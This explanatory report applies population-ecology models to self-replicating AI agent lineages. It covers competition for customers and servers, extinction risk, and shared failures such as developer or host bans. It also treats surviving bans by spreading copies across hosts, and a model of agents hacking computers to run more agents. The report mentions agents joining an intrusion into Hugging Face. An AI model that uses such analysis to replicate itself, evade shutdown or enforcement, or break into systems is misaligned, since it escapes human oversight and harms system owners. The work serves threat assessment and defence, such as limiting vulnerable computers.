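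Specialisation may protect AI agents less than it protects microbes. If a coder can become an equally good translator by changing its prompt, the two lineages gain equally from both kinds of work. Their zero-growth lines then run parallel, and the cheaper lineage excludes the other. Lasting differences are more likely to come from things a copy can't change in a day, such as licences and reviews on a particular platform.

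In a steady state, the number of lineages can't exceed the number of resources, except in exact ties. Faul and colleagues prove a version of this for microbes with randomly chosen traits, even when the species feed on each other's waste. They also cite work suggesting that the number of surviving species is at most half the number of resources. By analogy, buying services from each other would not let copies sustain more lineages than there are kinds of outside work.

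### Customers and servers

Customers and compute can't substitute for each other. A copy can't reproduce if it has plenty of work but no host will take it, or if it has free servers but no income. Ecologists call such resources *essential*. Phosphate and silicate are both essential to diatoms, and whichever is scarcer relative to need sets the growth rate. *Exploitative Competition of Microorganisms for Two Complementary Nutrients in Continuous Cultures* (Hsu, Cheng and Hubbell, 1981) works out the conditions for each possible outcome of competition for two essential resources.

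Suppose the first lineage and the cheaper rival do the same work again, but only a limited number of servers accept anonymous tenants, and their rents are fixed. A copy of the first lineage uses one server. A copy of the rival splits its model over two small servers, so it has to find two available at the same time. Each rival copy still costs $8 a day to run.

With fewer than 732 servers, both lineages could earn enough but run short of servers, and the first lineage wins because it can use a single free server. With more than 1,464, work is scarce and the rival wins because its costs are lower. In between, they coexist because a lack of work limits the first lineage and a lack of servers limits the rival. With 1,000 servers, there would be about 464 copies of the first lineage and 268 of the rival. Each rival copy would earn $13 a day, need $10.40, and save the rest because it can't spend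 it on more copies.

If the servers' owners raised the rent until demand matched supply, the same three outcomes would follow, with the boundaries at 600 and 1,200 servers. Higher rent would hurt the rival more because it needs two servers. The supply of compute can therefore determine which lineage survives as well as how many copies there are.

Whether diatoms win also depends on the ratio between resources. Sommer (1994) grew algae under different light conditions and with different ratios of silicon to nitrogen. Diatoms dominated at high ratios, and algae that need no silicon dominated at low ones. Light did not change the ratio at which dominance switched between the two groups, but it affected which species won within each group.

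### Exceptions to exclusion

The R* rule assumes a steady state. Armstrong and McGehee showed in 1980 that two species can persist on one resource if its level keeps rising and falling. This happens most naturally when the resource is alive. A predator that grows well on scarce prey can cause the prey population to rise and fall repeatedly. A second predator that needs more prey to break even can then persist if it grows faster than the first when prey is abundant. Hsu reports that in simulations this requires prey with a large enough carrying capacity.

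Paid work that arrives from outside is unlikely to start such a cycle by itself, but customers' demand may vary with the season. Suppose a second lineage has the same costs as the first and can earn up to $100 a day, but needs $8,000 of open work to earn half of that. If open work stays at $963, this newcomer earns $10.74 a day, less than its costs, and dies out. If open work instead spends half its time at $100 and half at $3,030, the first lineage still averages $13 a day, but the newcomer averages $14.35 and can enter the market. Whether both then persist depends on how much the newcomer lowers the peaks in open work.

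Fluctuations let lineages take turns in this way only if their income curves have different shapes. In the earlier example, the more productive rival earns twice as much as the first lineage, however much work is open. If the first lineage's average income is $13, the rival's is $26, which is still below the $30 it needs.

Separation in space also allows coexistence. Hsu describes the gradostat, a chain of chemostats that exchange fluid with their neighbours, so that nutrient is plentiful at one end and scarce at the other. Two species can coexist there, and calculations suggested that this becomes more likely with more vessels. Separate freelance platforms might have a similar effect if copies can move between them only slowly.

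A poison can also let two competitors coexist. Lenski and Hattingh modelled two species in a vessel with an antibiotic, where the resistant species removed the antibiotic from the water and so protected the vulnerable one. Hsu and Waltman found that the two could then coexist in a repeating cycle. Enforcement might work like the antibiotic. If investigators spend most of their time on a lineage that is hard to shut down, they have less time for an easier target, so the easier target's loss rate falls.

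With three or more essential resources, populations can create the fluctuations themselves. In Huisman and Weissing's 1999 simulations, each species used up the resource that another needed most, so the dominant species kept changing, either in cycles or chaotically. This allowed more species to survive than there were resources, even with a constant supply. Huisman and Weissing offered this as one answer to the *paradox of the plankton*, the question of why a lake with only a few limiting nutrients contains so many species. A population of agents that needs customers, compute and payment accounts has at least three essential resources, so lineages might keep replacing each other even if demand and costs never changed.

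## Small numbers, shared failures and teamwork

In theory, the lineage with the lowest break-even level takes over a market, but only if it survives its first few weeks. The equations so far treat a population as a smooth quantity that grows by 7.8% a day, but a single copy can't grow by a fraction. It either pays for a second copy or stops running before it has the money.

### Why a profitable lineage can die out

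Mathematicians describe small populations with a *birth-death process*, in which each member has a fixed chance per day of producing another and a fixed chance of disappearing, whatever happens to the rest. Let x be births per copy per day, y deaths per copy per day, and q the probability that a lineage with one founder eventually dies out. Then

q = y/(x + y) + [x/(x + y)] · q²

The first term is the chance that the founder stops before it copies itself. The second is the chance that it copies itself first, times the chance that both resulting lines die out. If births exceed deaths, the solution is q = y/x. *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics* (Tavaré, 2025) gives this result and extends it to several founders. With k founders, all k lines have to die out, so the probability is (y/x)^k.

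In the running example, a lineage's chance of dying out depends on how copies renew their leases. If a copy always pays for its own server first, births are (f − c)/b, or 0.088 a day in an empty market, and deaths equal the loss rate of 0.01 a day, so the probability is 0.11. If payments instead arrive at random and a lease can expire before the next payment, every lease bought counts as a birth and every lease that ends counts as a death. Births are then 0.121 a day and deaths 0.043, so the probability is 0.36. The average growth rate is 7.8% a day in both cases.

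Palamara, Carrara and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of demographic stochasticity and parameter uncertainty on predicting the establishment of introduced species*, used the same distinction to vary the size of random swings separately from average growth. Births minus deaths determine the average growth rate, and births plus deaths determine the size of the swings. In their simulations of invading species, a population with 1 birth and no deaths per member per day had the same average growth as one with 5.5 births and 4.5 deaths. With a single founder and no competitors, the first could never die out, while the second would die out 82% of the time.

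Newcomers to a full market are much more vulnerable. The table includes the cheaper rival from the competition between lineages. That rival is certain to win in the smooth equations.

| | 1 founder | 3 founders | 10 founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lineage, empty market, secure renewals | 11% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| First lineage, empty market, renewals by luck | 36% | 5% | 0.003% |
| Cheaper rival, full market, secure renewals | 48% | 11% | 0.06% |
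| Cheaper rival, full market, renewals by luck | 80% | 51% | 11% |

Lineages that fail this way usually fail early, after about 12 days on average in the empty market with secure renewals. Someone who looked only at lineages a few months old would miss most of the failures and overestimate a new lineage's chance of surviving.

### Savings and uneven income

In the birth-death process, a copy can reproduce on its first day. A real copy with a steady income first has to save $300, which takes 11.4 days in the example. Including this delay raises the risk for one founder only from 11% to 12%.

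Starting money makes a much larger difference, and the best use of it depends on the danger. With an extra $300, the founder could buy a second copy at once, which is the better protection against bans and faults. The risk would then fall from 12% to 1.5%, because shutdowns would have to stop both lines. If the main danger is a month without customers, the founder would be better protected by keeping the $300, which would cover its running costs for 30 days.

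Uneven income raises the risk even when the average stays the same. Epidemiologists see the same effect in diseases where a few people cause most infections. According to *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*, variation between individuals changes the probability of an epidemic even if the average number of new cases per person is fixed.

Suppose every copy earns $20 a day and always renews its lease. A lineage with one founder then dies out 30% of the time. Now suppose half of all new copies earn $36 a day for as long as they run, and the other half earn $4 a day and stop when their first lease expires. The average for a new copy is still $20 a day, but the lineage dies out 61% of the time, mostly in cases where the founder is a poor earner.

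Surviving lineages grow faster than before, at 3.4% a day instead of 2.3%, because a bad copy costs the lineage at most one lease, while a good one pays for new copies for months. This advantage shrinks if the copies share a wallet, since a poor earner can then keep renewing its lease with the others' money.

### How long an established population lasts

Chance matters much less once a population is large. If the only randomness is in individual births and deaths, the average time to extinction rises exponentially with the carrying capacity (reviewed in Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010, *Stochastic models of population extinction*).

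The effect is large even for small populations of copies. Suppose the example's market supports only ten copies, with work as easy to find as before and renewals that depend on luck. If open work adjusts at once, an established population lasts about 16 years on average. In a market for twenty copies, it lasts about 3,000 years. With secure renewals, even ten copies would last tens of thousands of years.

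No real population of programs will last that long, because the calculation leaves out events that affect all the copies at once. Ovaskainen and Meerson report that under strong, brief changes in shared conditions, the time to extinction rises only as a power of the carrying capacity. If bad conditions last long enough, the risk of extinction no longer depends on the carrying capacity.

### When all copies fail together

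Copies in one lineage run the same model and often share a host and a payment company. If the model's developer blocks them or the host closes their accounts, they may all stop on the same day.

Individual losses mostly average out. At a loss rate of 1% a day, a population of 732 loses about 7 copies a day, usually give or take 3. *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes* (2023) gives the general rule that individual luck causes swings proportional to the square root of the population, while shared conditions cause swings proportional to the population itself. A 1% chance each day that one fault stops every copy gives the same average loss per copy, but half of all lineages facing that risk are gone within 69 days, whether they have 10 copies or 10,000.

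Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, put shared failures at the centre of a model of AI evolution. Time passes in generations, each one a cycle of training and deployment. With probability p, a shock hits every instance of a lineage in the same generation. Without human help, the lineage's long-run growth per generation is

p · ln(h_A) + (1 − p) · ln(m)

Here h_A is the number of instances left after a shock for each instance before it, and m is the number each instance produces in a normal generation. (This m is not the loss rate from earlier sections.) The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one near-total loss can cancel many good generations.

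In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, p is 5% and m is 1.5. If half the instances survive a shock, the lineage grows quickly. If only 3 in 10,000 do, a typical lineage shrinks by 2% per generation in the long run. The average number of instances across all possible histories still grows by 42% per generation, because a few histories without shocks produce enormous populations.

In the running example, a lineage that grows by 7.8% a day and suffers a shared failure every 100 days on average can keep growing as long as at least about 1 copy in 2,400 survives each failure. A population of 732 therefore recovers from any failure that leaves at least one copy. If a tenth of the copies survive, the population returns to 600 in about two months.

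Spreading copies across hosts therefore makes a lineage much more likely to survive. Suppose a lineage uses two hosts, each with an independent 1% chance per day of closing all its accounts, and surviving copies can open new accounts on the other host within a day. Both hosts would close the accounts on the same day only about once in 27 years. A second host doesn't help if every copy depends on the same model provider and that provider cuts them off.

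A lineage that can't restart itself might depend on people to do it, the case covered by Lo and Zhao's main result. In their model, an instance can spend part of its resources on a service to humans. This slows its replication in normal times, but acts as insurance against shocks if people mostly restart the instances that helped them. With a 2% chance of a shock and a service that uses 10% of an instance's resources, selection favours at most 20% of instances providing the service. That share falls to zero once the lineage's own ability to restart reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

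Copies that pay for their own servers would probably be near the zero end of that range, since backups and spare accounts cost little compared with a tenth of their income. But Lo and Zhao's percentages depend on the length of a generation, and nobody has measured the values for real agents. The model's treatment of shared shocks is more reliable because it follows from how growth compounds.

### The EternalSeedBox simulation

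Dogariu and Pouwelse simulated the rent-paying servers of a system called EternalSeedBox. Each server shares freely licensed videos over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and holds a Bitcoin wallet. A person starts the first server. After that, each server decides on its own every 12 hours whether to start a child. It extends its lease when less than 30 days remain. If it can't afford to, it stops trying to extend it when 2 days are left and transfers its money to another server.

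A child receives a paid 30-day lease and 40% of its parent's remaining Bitcoin. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the actual server program in a simulation with a private Bitcoin network, a mock hosting company and a clock that shortened each day to about 22 seconds. The simulation is good evidence that the copying and payment software works, but the income in it was invented.

In the run without income, €10,000 paid for growth to 33 servers. The first server expired on day 49 and the last on day 153. Half of the servers lived for about 90 days, because a parent that can no longer afford another child has enough money left to run for about that long.

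The second run began with about €1,000 and added income. The fleet reached about 70 servers by day 60 and then moved between roughly 40 and 80 until day 510, when the computer running the simulation crashed. There were 268 births and 190 deaths.

The experimenters caused the fluctuations in this run, although a graph of it looks like a population fluctuating around its carrying capacity. Their computer could handle only 60 to 80 servers, so they stopped all income when the fleet reached 60 and restarted it when the fleet fell to 40. The fleet overshot both limits because servers had savings to spend after income stopped and needed time to build up money after it returned.

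Without the pauses, income would not have limited the fleet. The total payout grew in proportion to the number of servers, so adding a server did not reduce the others' income. Even after failed payments, each server received several times its rent on average.

To test for a natural limit, the experimenters would have to hold the total payout constant. Each server needs €3.27 a day, so the carrying-capacity formula predicts that €196 a day should support about 60 servers, with no pauses. Dogariu and Pouwelse note that each birth spreads the fleet's money more thinly, which should slow growth, but the pauses hid any such effect. They say a proper test would need a machine that can run several hundred servers.

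Real users probably wouldn't pay enough. Sold at cost, the fleet's storage would be €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times the commercial price. Dogariu and Pouwelse expect the only customers to be people who want material that other services refuse to host.

The fleet's servers also shared several weak points. Each was designed to check one code repository every minute and install whatever it found there, without verifying who wrote it, so anyone who stole a single password could have changed or destroyed the whole fleet. All the servers were also rented from one hosting company. The simulation switched off the code updates and included no hosting outages, so the fleet's 510 days of survival are no evidence that it could withstand shared failures.

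### The inherited caution trait

Each EternalSeedBox server inherits a number called caution, which changes slightly at random with each birth. This number sets how much money a parent must keep after paying for a child, from 81 days of rent at the lowest setting to 114 at the highest. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected more cautious servers to survive income pauses better and less cautious ones to multiply faster when money was plentiful.

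Only half of this happened. After day 200, less cautious servers had 0.0294 children a day while income flowed, about 50% more than the 0.0198 for cautious ones. But cautious servers died slightly more often during the pauses, at 0.0088 a day compared with 0.0066. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution, probably because the pauses were too short for savings to matter.

The fleet's make-up doesn't clearly support that conclusion. At day 450, the most cautious of three groups was 43% of the fleet and the least cautious 40%, while the middle group had fallen from 43% at day 90 to 16%. If low caution had a large and lasting advantage, the most cautious group should have shrunk. There was only one run, with fewer than 100 servers alive at a time, so chance could explain much of the pattern, particularly since children resemble their parents and a few rich servers had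 many descendants.

### Teamwork and the critical population

Copies may help each other as well as compete for work, but the models so far include only the competition. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in water containing colloidal silver when they were in a group than when they were alone. Biologists now speak of an *Allee effect* when growth per member rises with population size. In a strong Allee effect, a population below a critical size shrinks and one above it grows.

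Crawley and Tanaka predict a strong Allee effect among AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. Let τ be the average time that one attempt takes, κ the number of agents a success adds per existing agent, and μ the fraction of agents lost during an attempt. If each agent works alone and succeeds with probability q, then

τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if it is below. Additions and losses both rise in proportion to N, so whether the population grows depends only on the ability of an individual agent, however many agents there are at the start.

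If the agents make one joint attempt, its chance of success, p(N), can rise with their number:

τ · dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat hacking as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra step of depth solves a fixed fraction of the remaining cases but multiplies the amount of searching. If agents divide the search without duplicating each other's work,

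p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) · (N/N_ref)^(−β)

where p_ref is the success rate of a tested group of N_ref agents and β measures how much they gain from working together. Growth begins where p(N) reaches μ/κ, at a population of

N_crit = N_ref · [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035. The critical population is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^28.6, or about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population that would shrink, although 500 of the same agents could multiply. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually and measure how their hacking ability changes. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for teams on hacking-related tasks only go up to 16 agents.

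There is some evidence that agents cooperate this way. In a 2026 OpenAI test, agents used a message board to share weaknesses they had found, and according to Lo and Zhao, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the company Hugging Face.

The critical population depends heavily on β. When Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other values unchanged, that range gives critical populations from about 1,800 down to 88. They warn that three data points can't establish the shape of the curve.

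Larger teams have been tested on programming tasks. *Agensh* (2026) reports that going from 1 to 128 agents raised the average share of software tests passed on five hard tasks from 19.31% to 28.78%. On one task, 1,024 agents passed 55.06% and a single agent passed 33.89%. Treating these shares as success rates gives a β of about 0.026 for the first result and 0.056 for the second, close to Crawley and Tanaka's example. Writing software differs from breaking into computers, so these results support the general size of the gain from teamwork more than any particular threshold.

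### Shared luck in a joint attempt

Crawley and Tanaka's equation tracks the average population, but a joint attempt succeeds or fails for all agents at once. Suppose a success adds 50% to the population and 10% of agents are lost during every attempt. At the critical size of 463, one attempt in five succeeds. In a typical run of five attempts, the one success multiplies the population by 1.4 and each of the four failures multiplies it by 0.9, which leaves it 8% smaller.

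Under the logarithmic growth rule for shared shocks, typical populations grow only if the success rate is above about 24%, which requires about 1,900 agents. Smaller losses per attempt bring the required number back towards 463. For example, it is about 530 with losses of 1% and additions of 5%. Making several independent attempts at once would also reduce the effect of luck, but each team would be smaller and less likely to succeed.

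### A threshold and a ceiling

Because Crawley and Tanaka assume that resources never run short, a population above the threshold grows without limit in their model. The following extension, which is new here, relaxes that assumption. Suppose that the number of agents added per existing agent falls as the population grows, in proportion to

1/(1 + N/100,000)

At 100,000 agents, each success then adds half as many agents per existing agent as it would in a small population. The table shows how many agents are added for each one lost, using Crawley and Tanaka's other values. The population grows where this number is above 1.

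| Agents | Resources never run short | Resources become scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 480 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| 63,000 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| 200,000 | 1.77 | 0.59 |

Scarcity raises the threshold only from 463 to about 480, but it adds a ceiling near 63,000. Populations between the two grow towards the ceiling, and larger ones shrink to it. The value of 100,000 is arbitrary, and a smaller one would bring the threshold and the ceiling closer together. If the value is below about 9,100, both disappear and a population of any size shrinks. Defenders could therefore prevent takeoff by making vulnerable computers scarce enough, even if they could not change the agents' ability or teamwork.

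Teamwork can also limit the population by itself. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's variations, coordination is so hard in large groups that useful work peaks at 1,500 agents and then falls. The population grows only when it is between about 761 and 2,610. They note that this limit requires unavoidable congestion, because agents that could split into separate teams or leave some members idle would not lose ability as their numbers grew.

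Copies that earn their income honestly could face a threshold for a simpler reason, which is that some costs don't depend on how many copies there are. Suppose the lineage in the running example needs a registered company, with a human director and business accounts, at a total of $500 a day. One copy in an empty market has about $23 a day left after covering its break-even income, far too little to pay for this. The lineage grows only if

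N · (f − f*) > 500

which holds between about 22 and 690 copies. Below 22, the surplus is too small to cover the fixed cost. Above 690, crowding has reduced it too far.

A sponsor could get the lineage past this threshold by paying for the first 22 copies, which would cost $6,600 at $300 each. Paying for a few more would be safer, since some might be lost early. Even after the population had grown, a shared failure could push it back below the threshold. If only 20 of 690 copies were left, this lineage would shrink and die out unless someone paid for more copies, whereas a lineage with no fixed costs would almost certainly grow back.
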